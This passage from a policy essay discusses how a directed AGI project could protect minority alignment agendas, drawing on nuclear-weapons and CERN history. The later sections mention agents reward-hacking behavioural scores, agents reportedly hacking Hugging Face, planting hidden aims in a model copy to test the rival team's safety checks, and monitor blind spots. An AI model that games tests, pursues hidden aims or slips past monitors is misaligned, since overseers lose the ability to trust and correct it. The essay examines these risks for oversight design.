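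Two features of the case would be hard to reproduce in alignment research. A measurement ended work on the plutonium gun, and the gun's supporters accepted the result because they agreed on what a fission rate was. A failed alignment method might never produce such a clear signal. Implosion's supporters also shared the leadership's goal and theory of physics, so Oppenheimer was funding a backup for his own plan. A chief scientist, by contrast, may think that supporters of a rival alignment paradigm misunderstand the problem.

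A project may discard a method it later needs, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium separation. Its leaders rejected thermal diffusion at the start, but the physicist Philip Abelson continued working on it independently for the Navy. In June 1944, when the main separation methods were in trouble, Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's method to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. The project had been treating the methods as competitors and now combined them. The rejected method was available because another organisation had paid for it. A directed AGI project with no rivals would have to fund work on rejected methods itself to keep them available.

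### Size of the share and the smallest useful grant

A reserve should be large enough for a few alternatives to produce informative results. If each alternative needs 5% of the project's compute, a 15% reserve supports three. Splitting the same 15% among 15 teams might leave none of them with enough. After two years, each team would have only small-scale results, and the leadership could fairly say that no team had shown its alternative works.

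The smallest useful grant will differ between agendas. A team working on formal guarantees may need mathematicians more than chips, while an interpretability team needs access to the largest model and enough compute to study it. A reserve defined only in money could harm both teams, and one that supplied compute only for last year's models could harm the interpretability team.

American fusion research shows what can happen when an alternative needs more than a small grant. From around 1970 the programme favoured the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. In 1986 the government finished building a large magnetic mirror, a rival design, at the Livermore laboratory in California. The machine cost $372 million, and the government closed it for budgetary reasons before researchers could use it for a fusion experiment. Smaller projects on alternative designs continued, but a small machine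 cannot show that a design would work in a power plant.

A project can fund more ideas by working in stages. Ten teams could start with 0.5% of the compute each, and the project could then raise the two most promising to 5%. If the other eight kept their small grants, the total would be 14%. Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, argued similarly in 1959 that because early studies are relatively cheap and first estimates are unreliable, a manager should start several and cut the list as the estimates improve. The early stage would also admit new ideas, which a fixed list of three schools would not.

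Promoting small teams solely on their behavioural test results would be unfair, because those most similar to the favoured approach would win. It would be better to choose teams partly for how differently their approaches could fail.

### Who allocates the reserve

The chief scientist cannot control the reserve, since that would defeat its purpose, but someone has to choose among the proposals.

An outside panel could allocate the reserved funding and compute. It can ask technical questions, compare failure conditions and explain its decisions to the body that appointed it, but expert reviewers tend to reject risky and unfamiliar work. Wu and O'Connor discuss lotteries as a way around this problem.

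In a typical partial lottery, reviewers reject the weakest applications, may accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a version of this for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began a trial in 2017. A weighted lottery would give the reviewers' favourites better odds without excluding the others. With a lottery, reviewers do not have to rank proposals too similar in quality to separate, and a chief scientist cannot influence the draw.

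Even with a funding lottery, the initial screening can introduce bias. Wu and O'Connor cite research suggesting that a lottery with a quality threshold may preserve the funding gap between Black and white applicants in the United States, because the gap already exists at the screening stage. In an AGI project, screeners who all favoured behavioural tests could reject every formal methods proposal as unsound before the draw. Screeners should therefore check only that a proposal is competent, safe and different from what the project already funds.

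Lotteries are also badly suited to long programmes. An agenda with a one in four chance in each annual draw would have a 42% chance of receiving nothing for three years. With only a handful of serious alternatives, the project could lose the most important one through bad luck, which is what it was trying to avoid. A lottery makes more sense for the small early grants than for the 5% shares.

An individual sponsor can back an idea that a committee would reject. Oppenheimer played this role for implosion at Los Alamos. The appointing body could choose three sponsors from different schools of thought and let each allocate 5% of the compute without the others' agreement. Sponsors could make mistakes or favour their friends, so they should serve for a fixed period, publish their reasons within the project, and not be able to fund their own teams.

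These methods could be combined. A lottery could award the small grants, and sponsors could decide which teams to expand. A panel could then check only whether the expanded agendas would all fail for the same reason.

### When to end a protected agenda

Protection for minority agendas has to end eventually, or the reserve will fill with laboratories that nobody dares to close. Zollman wrote in a later paper that diversity should last long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents agreement. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes the passage, along with his warning that limiting information and starting researchers with extreme beliefs can each help, but that combining them makes the diversity too stable. An AGI project that guaranteed each school funding and also kept it from seeing the others' results could have the same problem.

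Frequent reviews would be a mistake, however. Suppose the project closes the programme if the method that works 55% of the time succeeds in fewer than half the trials in any review. With three reviews, each looking only at the latest 100 trials, the project would wrongly close the programme about 35% of the time. With one review of all 300 trials, it would do so only about 4% of the time. Both approaches use the same amount of evidence, but with three separate reviews, one unlucky batch of 100 trials is enough to close the programme.

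Evidence from medical research also supports patient funding. In a 2011 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Howard Hughes supports individual scientists for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH mostly funds defined projects for shorter periods and is less forgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes investigators produced far more highly cited papers and explored more new topics, but they also produced more papers that did poorly.

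The institute chooses its investigators for their promise, and even a careful comparison group may not remove that advantage. It also supports people, while a reserve would support agendas. But more successes together with more failures is what you would expect if scientists were taking bigger risks. An AGI project could not wait five years to review an agenda, as medicine can, but it could let each agenda complete a set number of large experiments before review. For example, an interpretability programme might have a right to finish three tests on the project's largest model before anyone could close it, however long the queue for compute.

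The project should state in advance what would justify closing a minority agenda. An agenda might end when it fails a test its own team helped to design, when another method can do everything it promised, or when its team can no longer name an experiment that would change anyone's mind. The project should apply similar tests to the favoured paradigm. If the leadership can excuse its own failures as early difficulties while counting a rival's failures as final, the reviews will just protect the leadership's own approach.

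Compute from a closed agenda should also go to another alternative, not back to the main approach. Otherwise the chief scientist would benefit whenever a minority agenda failed, and the reserve would shrink each time, even though its purpose is to test ideas that may turn out to be wrong.

When a project closes a team, it could let the staff choose among several more successful teams instead of moving them all to the most successful one. *Better than best* (Wu 2024) gives a reason to do this. In its simulations of complex problems, groups whose members followed a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always followed the best one.

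### The 25% floor and one team per agenda

Petropoulos and colleagues come closest to proposing a reserved share in their CERN for AI blueprint. They would commit at least 25% of the institution's compute and staff spending to foundational programmes, because resources might otherwise drift towards quick wins and immediate applications. At the scale they propose, this minimum could be worth several billion euros over the first three years.

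The floor protects basic research from product development, but it doesn't protect one alignment paradigm from another. Any AI company would want to reduce how often its model makes things up, and that work counts as foundational, so a Director of Research could comply with the rule by spending the whole 25% on it.

A small change to the founding agreement would fix much of this. The agreement could reserve a third of the floor (about 8% of the institution's compute and staff spending) for programmes that the Director of Research did not select, and require those programmes to differ from the main approach in what counts as evidence of success.

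Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each safety agenda, which gives the agenda protections that a guaranteed minimum of compute does not. A team has a leader who can argue for it, members who know the work, and a name that someone must publicly remove to close it. But without that guaranteed minimum, a team can still have too little compute to do its work.

Separate teams may also be too similar. She offers Superalignment and Constitutional AI only as illustrations of agendas that might have their own teams. Constitutional AI uses AI ratings based on written principles, and OpenAI's Superalignment team published research on using weak models to supervise strong ones. Dung and Mai put both techniques in a group that shares almost all its failure conditions. A project could therefore follow the recommendation exactly and end up with two teams whose methods would fail under almost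 all the same conditions.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of reserved compute. In July 2023, it said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources, that the team never received the 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, which is consistent with Leike's account.

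The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it would have later. If the company had 100 units of compute then and doubled that every year, it would have 1,600 units by July 2027, and the team's 20 units would be little more than 1% of the total. The share would be smaller still if OpenAI meant to spread those 20 units over the four years. A reserve for a directed project should therefore be a percentage of current compute, recalculated at least every few months.

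OpenAI's chief scientist ran Superalignment and the company had announced it publicly, yet OpenAI could still deny the team chips because the compute pledge did not bind the people who allocated them. A reserve that restricts only the chief scientist would leave the same gap. The rule has to bind whoever controls the data centres, and the protected teams need priority in the queue, since compute that arrives after the next model has been trained is of little use to them.

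Leike soon joined Anthropic and continued his alignment research there, an option he would not have had in a directed project with no rivals. The appointing body of such a project would need to find out, while a team still existed, that it was not getting the chips it had been promised. To do this, the body would need the data centres' own usage records, which someone outside the leadership could compare with the promised amounts each month.

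## A second team under separate leadership

Even with a reserved share of compute, researchers on a minority agenda still work for the chief scientist. The appointing body could go further and divide the alignment work between two teams inside the project, each with its own scientific head, budget and hiring. Each head would report only to the appointing body, which should choose the two from different schools of thought.

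| What the chief scientist controls | With a reserved share | With a second team |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and budget | Everything outside the reserve | The first team's allocation |
| Hiring and promotion | Posts throughout the project | Posts in the first team |
| Tests that define success | Usually all of them, including those that judge the minority agenda | The first team's tests |
| What staff may share | All results | The first team's results, if a separate office handles secrecy |
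| Access to the appointing body | Reports on all the research | Reports on the first team only |

A second team also gives unhappy researchers somewhere to go. An interpretability researcher who had lost her compute could move to the other team instead of resigning, provided her old boss could not block the transfer. Transfer requests could also alert the appointing body to problems, even if it did not understand the research. If a third of one team asked to join the other within a year, the body would have reason to investigate.

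### How the United States got a second weapons laboratory

The American nuclear weapons programme has had two rival design laboratories since 1952, when the Atomic Energy Commission opened one at Livermore, California, in addition to Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop it and lobbied a reluctant Commission for a competing laboratory. The Commission's resistance weakened in late 1951, when the Air Force took Teller's side, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). Teller briefed the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), the Air Force's chief scientist, David Griggs, got him the meeting.

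Barton Hacker, Livermore's historian, considers the story of Teller against the Commission partisan and incomplete. In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), he gives much of the credit for the laboratory to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, approached Lawrence about a second laboratory in December 1951. Lawrence already had a site, a former naval air base where he was building a giant accelerator, and young physicists who had done well in a 1951 weapons test. The two main opponents, J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, later said that this combination had changed their minds.

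Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a projected budget of $600,000. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) says that Livermore's charter was to pursue designs deliberately different from those of Los Alamos. But Hacker, who worked from the archives, found that neither the university nor the Commission cared much about a formal mission, and that Livermore's first job was to support Los Alamos. Livermore's designs seem to have become different partly because its novice designers looked for ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. An AGI project should not count on its teams diverging in this way, so its founding agreement should specify how they must differ.

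The Livermore novices' first designs failed when tested in 1953 and 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful, according to an article that Los Alamos itself published, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman 2023). Yet by the time Livermore's designs began to work in 1955, it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million. In 1957 the Navy chose it to design the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, and by the end of the 1960s it had designed most of the country's strategic warheads. Two years of failed tests would have been an easy excuse to close a small programme inside Los Alamos, but Livermore had its own leaders and powerful outside supporters.

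Los Alamos and Livermore came to work very differently. Bruce Goodwin, a designer who moved from Los Alamos to Livermore in 1985, says in Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* that he had to learn "how to do everything all over again". Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, attributes the laboratories' strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition, Livermore's position as the "second lab" and an informal rule against duplicating work. That rule would be useful in an alignment project because, without it, two teams can drift towards whatever the appointing body seems to like.

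### Better work or a larger arsenal

The National Academies committee thought the competition had been very productive. The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and the results included warheads small enough for submarine missiles and explosives less likely to go off by accident. The committee relied partly on its members' own experience of nuclear weapons work, so it may have been inclined to view the system favorably.

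Los Alamos tested the first thermonuclear device in November 1952, when Livermore had been open for only two months. Washington Monthly reports that historians think the rivalry between the labs was probably worth the bad feeling because it produced the hydrogen bomb sooner, but the timing makes that a weak reason. The prospect of a competitor may still have hurried Los Alamos along.

According to *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a newspaper article reposted by Philosophy of Science Portal, Francis thinks competition between the laboratories drove innovation in the arms race as much as competition with the Soviet Union did. She did the thesis as research for Livermore, with sponsorship from the US Department of Energy, so she isn't simply an outside critic.

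Both sides could be right, because they mostly disagree about whether the extra weapons were good. The laboratories competed to give the armed forces what they asked for. Two alignment teams would likewise compete to produce whatever the appointing body rewarded, and if it rewarded the more capable model, the competition could make the project less safe.

The best example of one laboratory correcting the other came outside the competition for contracts. In the 1980s, Livermore studies suggested that a nuclear explosion could power an X-ray laser able to destroy missiles in flight, and Teller promoted the idea vigorously. Los Alamos scientists showed that the concept was infeasible. They had the clearances and expertise to check the claim, and they did not work for the people who had made it.

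### Two detectors at CERN

Physicists built ATLAS and CMS, the CERN experiments with elected spokespersons, to look for many of the same things. They sit at different points on the collider ring, so each records its own collisions. CMS bends particles with one very strong cylindrical magnet, while ATLAS combines a weaker one with large ring-shaped magnets. CMS measures photons with crystals, and ATLAS uses liquid argon. Each collaboration has its own software and analysis teams.

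On 4 July 2012 the ATLAS and CMS teams both announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted in the 1960s. Each had reached about five standard deviations, the field's usual threshold for a discovery. Without a new particle, chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. In the papers that followed, ATLAS put the mass at 126.0 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) and CMS at 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6, so the two figures were consistent.

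Each experiment had almost ruled out chance on its own. The second result mattered because the five-standard-deviation figure does not cover mistakes nobody has thought of, such as a miscalibrated detector or a software error. The same mistake is unlikely to affect two different detectors and produce the same mass. The experiments could still share an error in the theory both used to predict what ordinary collisions look like. Chance can also mislead both experiments. In December 2015 both saw a modest excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, which disappeared when they collected more data the next year.

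### Which kind an alignment project needs

ATLAS and CMS used different methods to answer the same question. Before either experiment reported a result, physicists had agreed on the question and on how strong the evidence had to be. Livermore, by contrast, tried designs that Los Alamos had neglected and also pursued other aims, such as fusion energy and the use of nuclear explosions in civil engineering.

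An alignment project needs independent checks whenever it must decide whether a model is safe. But two teams that trust the same kind of evidence could share a blind spot. Suppose each team wrongly passes 20% of unsafe models. If their errors were independent, only 4% would get past both. Now suppose that 10% of unsafe models exploit an assumption both teams make and always pass, while the teams' remaining errors are independent. Each team would still pass 20% of unsafe models, but about 11% would get past both, so nearly half the benefit of the second team would be lost.

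So the teams should work in different paradigms, like the weapons laboratories, and examine the same model, like two detectors looking for the same particle. If the project can support only one kind of separation, separate paradigms seem more valuable, because an experiment is easy to copy later but a neglected approach takes years to build up.

Alignment lacks the decisive experiments that both precedents had. A nuclear test showed whether a warhead worked, and enough collisions would show whether a particle existed. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and what Los Alamos and Livermore did next is probably a better model for alignment than their Cold War competitions.

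### How each team could attack the other's safety claims

Since 2008, a team at each laboratory has independently assessed the other's warheads, using its own methods and computer models and reporting directly to the director who asked for the assessment. The laboratories deliberately develop their simulation codes separately, although they share a supercomputer. Both have more confidence in a result when codes built on different assumptions agree, and their scientists look for the reason when the codes disagree. They settled some long-standing differences about how plutonium behaves by studying where each laboratory's approach did and did not fit the data.

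Current law, which PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces, adds two checks. Each director must use a "red team" that includes experts from the other national security laboratories to challenge the assessments. The government may also set up teams from the rival laboratory, which have access to all the test data and must do their own calculations and experiments. The directors' reports summarise these teams' findings and must reach the president unchanged.

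An AGI project could adapt this for every model it wants to use or release. The team that aligned the model would write down why it believed the model was safe and what result would prove it wrong. The other team would then get the model, its training records, a fixed amount of compute and perhaps 30 days to find such a result with its own tools. It could also secretly train a copy of the model to pursue a hidden aim, to see whether the first team's tests caught it. Both schools could then count how often the tests caught planted aims, although an aim that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. The teams would swap roles for the next model.

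The first team should be able to reply before anyone else reads the criticism. In a competition to design a new warhead in the 2000s, each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting that included defence officials. The reviews improved both designs, but in 2015 the National Academies found that the laboratories still resented how they had been conducted. The Academies recommended that competitors discuss criticisms among scientists before presenting results to outsiders. An AGI project would need a deadline for that discussion, after which the criticism and the reply would go unedited to the appointing body and the review board.

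The warhead assessments work well partly because no funding depends on them, so there is "no winner and no loser". An attack on a safety claim can't be as free of consequences, since it may stop a release. But the project could make sure that the result affected only the model, and not how much compute either team received the next year. Otherwise a team could gain by exaggerating flaws it found in the other's work.

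Even an honest second team will raise false alarms. Near the end of the Cold War, according to Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists wrongly concluded that the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, was unsafe and advised against building it. If each alignment team wrongly rejected 10% of safe models, and their errors were independent, requiring both teams to approve would block 19% of safe models. The review board should therefore settle disagreements instead of giving either team a veto.

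The National Academies committee found few cases in which a nuclear review had forced a major change of course. It thought the greatest benefit might come before the review, when designers check their own work because they know experts will read it. The committee also found no clear case of a review missing a problem, but some missed problems would be hard to discover without nuclear tests.

### What a second team costs

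If each team trained its own frontier model, each would have about half the compute. If compute doubles every year, both would be a year behind a single team with all of it. The project could avoid most of this delay by training one model and giving each team a copy to align, much as the ATLAS and CMS experiments share a collider. If the second team took 10% of the compute, the delay would be less than two months. However, both copies would share any flaw that came from the original training.

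Staff are harder to divide than chips, because a project can buy more chips but may not find more experts. Each team also needs enough work to keep its skills. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, set up a California branch in 1956 to design its own systems alongside the main site in New Mexico. At times Sandia moved work to the branch, which did not have enough to maintain its expertise. Into the 1990s the two sites checked each other's work, but Sandia later spread a single programme across both. In 2015 the National Academies recommended that Sandia use independent teams again on its most important problems. Two teams inside an AGI project could be merged in the same way, since each merger can look efficient when it happens. The National Academies also noted concerns that Los Alamos and Livermore, which are separate laboratories, were becoming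 too alike as they exchanged staff and shared methods.

Thorough checks also take time, and an AGI project would have only weeks. In the 1990s the two weapons laboratories each spent several years examining the same warhead, and the government then replaced the exercise with reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

Rivalry may also become an end in itself. One Livermore scientist joked in the late 1980s, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." A team that sees the other team as the enemy may hide its failures, or promise an aligned model sooner than it can safely deliver one.

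The second leader could also become as entrenched as the first. Livermore added about a thousand employees during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, even though nobody knew whether weapons tests would resume. Two alignment teams could come to criticize each other only mildly while both opposing newcomers. Both heads should therefore serve limited terms that end on different dates, and the project would still need to reserve resources for ideas that neither team likes.

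Many supporters of a central project want one in order to end races between developers. Forethought notes that proposals for an international AI project generally require all frontier development to take place inside it. A second team could restart the race within the project, although a single appointing body could at least stop both teams. One of Forethought's research notes suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones. The project could similarly let its teams compete at aligning and testing models but not at making them more capable. But some approaches to alignment require a different kind of training from the start. A second team working on one of them would need its own training run, and the appointing body would have to limit the size of that run.

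## How secrecy and automated research weaken the checks

Second teams, review boards and dissent channels need people who understand the research and do not owe their position to the chief scientist. Secrecy makes those people harder to find, and AI systems that do research make it easier for the leadership to proceed without them.

### Clearances and compartments

A government would have good reasons to keep a directed AGI project secret, since a thief who copied its strongest model would have most of what the project had spent billions to build. As in weapons research, it would probably use security clearances, along with compartments that limit even people with a clearance to the secrets their own jobs require.

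Requiring clearances would leave few candidates for a review board. Suppose 200 scientists outside the project could judge an interpretability programme. If a quarter of them were willing and able to get a clearance, 50 would remain. If the project had already hired or funded 30 of those, the appointing body would have only 20 people from whom to pick a panel that represents several schools of thought. The scientists who refused to apply might also include the project's sharpest critics.

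Reviewers who did join would depend on the project for access to models that nobody else could study, and that access would help their careers. A reviewer who wanted another term would have a reason to keep criticism mild, even if nobody threatened to revoke their clearance as the government revoked Oppenheimer's.

Dissenters in a secret project would lose the ability to publish. The neuroscientists who opposed the Human Brain Project could explain in a journal what was wrong with it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a public post. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure increased public anxiety about AI. A researcher leaving a secret project could give the same general warning but not the technical reasons for it, and the government could reply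 that the researcher had not seen all the relevant information. That might be true, because compartments would limit what each researcher knew. For example, if the leadership cut two teams' compute by a fifth, neither team might know about the other's loss.

Secrecy also affects the remaining checks. A term limit would still remove the chief scientist on time, but nearly every qualified successor would already work for the project. A reserved share of compute would do little for a team without permission to access the largest model. Compartments could help two rival teams stay independent, but whoever controlled the compartments could also stop one team from examining the other's model.

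### The upper security tier

Under the CERN for AI blueprint, the leadership would place each programme in the upper or lower security tier at the end of its three-month trial. Suppose an interpretability team finds the part of a model's computation that makes it refuse to help with weapons. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could use the finding to remove the refusals, so the leadership could reasonably put the team in the upper tier. The team would then lose most of its university partners and much of its freedom to publish, and few outsiders could argue that it deserved more compute. This could happen without the Director of Research intending any of it.

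Outsiders would also lose access to the models as they became more capable. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest releasing the early models openly and giving later, more dangerous ones only to licensed companies. The project would keep the most dangerous models itself and let customers send them questions. At that last stage, an outside scientist could still run behavioural tests, which require only the model's answers, but couldn't do interpretability research, which requires the model itself. A sensible security rule would therefore let outsiders check the evidence that one school of alignment research prefers but not the evidence that another prefers.

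The project could reduce this bias by letting teams publish methods tested on older, openly released models. Secrecy decisions could also expire after a year unless the Mission Alignment Board, which the leadership does not appoint, renewed them. The board would sometimes err towards secrecy too, since its members would not want to be responsible for a leak. Petropoulos and colleagues mention a more speculative possibility, that AI tools could let outsiders check sensitive work without seeing its contents.

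### An outside review of secret research

METR's recent work at Anthropic is a useful test of how much outside judgement is possible when research is secret. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The reviewers wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and they saw data on unreleased models.

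Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers stated their main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledged (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

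A directed project could handle this better, because the members of its appointing body could hold clearances and read the full report. They would also benefit from a reviewer who reads both the secret and public versions of what the leadership writes. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers much less reason for concern than the private version.

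Despite having confidential access, METR (2026) found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic had cited was weak evidence. Anthropic also gave METR a private supplement for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which included Anthropic's internal review of the report.

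However, Anthropic invited METR and could decide not to invite it again. A directed project would need a standing panel whose members keep their university posts, hold clearances from an agency outside the project and choose some of the questions. METR examined the speed of research but not whether the company had chosen the right approach to alignment, so the panel's remit would have to explicitly include the project's choice of approach.

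The panel's findings could reach the public after a delay. American law already requires something similar of the Department of Defense. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the secretary sends Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year, and the reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that would threaten national security. Scientists waited about 25 years to examine the General Advisory Committee's case against the hydrogen bomb, much too late to affect the decision. An AGI project could publish a dispute about method once it had replaced the model in question. Outside researchers would learn what the disagreement was about, while rivals would learn mostly about an obsolete system.

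### How much research AI systems do now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic compiled the figures from its own records and used its own models to make the ratings.

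OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurement, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

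METR's November assessment is newer and comes from outside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

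### Why resignation loses its force

If 500 researchers do all of a project's work and 100 of them resign, the project loses a fifth of its research labour. If AI systems do nine-tenths of the work, the same resignations remove about 2%. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more while people still set the direction. A chief scientist at such a company would need to persuade very few colleagues.

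For now, people are still needed to check the work. Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the 100 people who resigned had been checking a fifth of the AI's output, the project would have to slow down or check less, and a leader in a hurry might check less. A founding agreement that required human approval for important changes would therefore protect both safety and the staff's power to refuse.

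Automated research could also make a leader easier to dismiss. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, and that threat would be weaker if AI did most of the work. The appointing body would benefit only if it controlled the data centres and the accounts used to instruct the AI systems. A chief scientist who controlled them could be harder to remove than Altman was.

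New researchers may also become scarcer. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The company's study could not show that AI caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a project that hired few junior researchers would have fewer people not yet committed to an approach, and fewer future leaders.

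### Who writes the tests, and who marks them

About 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If a project's leaders measured alignment only by behaviour, that many agents would search for ways to improve behaviour scores, and might find some that raise the scores without making the model safer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

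A human researcher who doubts a test can complain to colleagues or try something else on the side. AI agents mostly work on what their instructions specify. They sometimes depart from those instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But that was a safety failure, and a project cannot rely on such departures to continue work on a neglected idea.

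Models may also help to judge research. If a project trained a model on written principles, using ratings from supporters of that approach, the model could mark interpretability results down without anyone having asked it to. The project could easily test for this by giving the model the same 100 results twice, labelled once as interpretability work and once as work on written principles, and comparing the marks. A second judge, trained by the rival team, would help to catch errors that do not depend on the label, though both judges might still share a bias from their original training.

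### Cheap labour and scarce compute

Automated research could help minority agendas more than any rule would. A team of four that could never hire 40 assistants might be able to run 40 agents. The gain depends on what limits the team's work. The table shows what happens to two hypothetical programmes, whose experiments each take 12 weeks today, as agents speed up the human part of the work.

| Programme | Research labour | Computing time | Total today | If labour is 10 times faster | If labour is 100 times faster |
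|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantees | 11 weeks | 1 week | 12 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| Interpretability on the largest model | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 2.1 weeks |

Agents alone could make the interpretability experiment at most six times faster, because it would still need two weeks on the chips. The agents need chips too, so a small team could not use them if its reserved share of compute covered only experiments. If the favoured approach has far more compute for its agents, it may pull further ahead even while the minority agenda moves faster than it ever has.

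During a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety. In research that AI was driving, the share was about 12%. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power. That caution was fair while people did the work, but as agents take over the time-consuming part, compute will become a better measure of which agendas a project takes seriously.

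A minority team would also be limited by how much of its agents' output it could read. Anthropic estimated that in some teams, reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week. Four people could not properly check the work of 400 agents, so the team would probably need more staff as well as more chips.

### Limits on automated research

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to approve a plan for automated research. The plan would list research agendas, set red lines on how much authority AI systems could have, and put a hard limit on how far they could speed up the work. She reasons that research going 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, so a project with 50 reviewers would need 1,500.

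A limit on how much AI speeds up research would be hard to enforce because the speed-up is hard to measure. If the limit were 2.5, METR's estimate for Anthropic would not settle whether the company had exceeded it, since the plausible range ran from about 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The board could more easily enforce limits on things it can count, such as the number of agents, the chips they use and the changes to training code made without human approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes other measures, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert oversight.

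But a slower project can be just as committed to one paradigm, so the plan's list of research topics matters more for minority agendas than the speed limit does. If the safety teams wrote the list jointly, the largest team could leave out the smallest team's topics. Each team should write its own entry, and the board should see any entry that the leadership wants to drop.

The project could then assign agents to every agenda on the list. Each agenda's supporters should write its agents' instructions and tests, because a supporter of behavioural testing could give interpretability agents a task they were bound to fail. Agents would be most useful for running experiments. Asking them to argue for the minority view would be less promising if they had the same effect as the appointed devil's advocates in Nemeth's studies, though those advocates were people.

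### Opening the logs

Outside reviewers could check how the project uses its agents by reading the logs, but nobody could read them all. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, of which its monitor blocked roughly 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person sees about 50 of them. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they would not flag an agent that followed instructions to deprive a research programme of resources.

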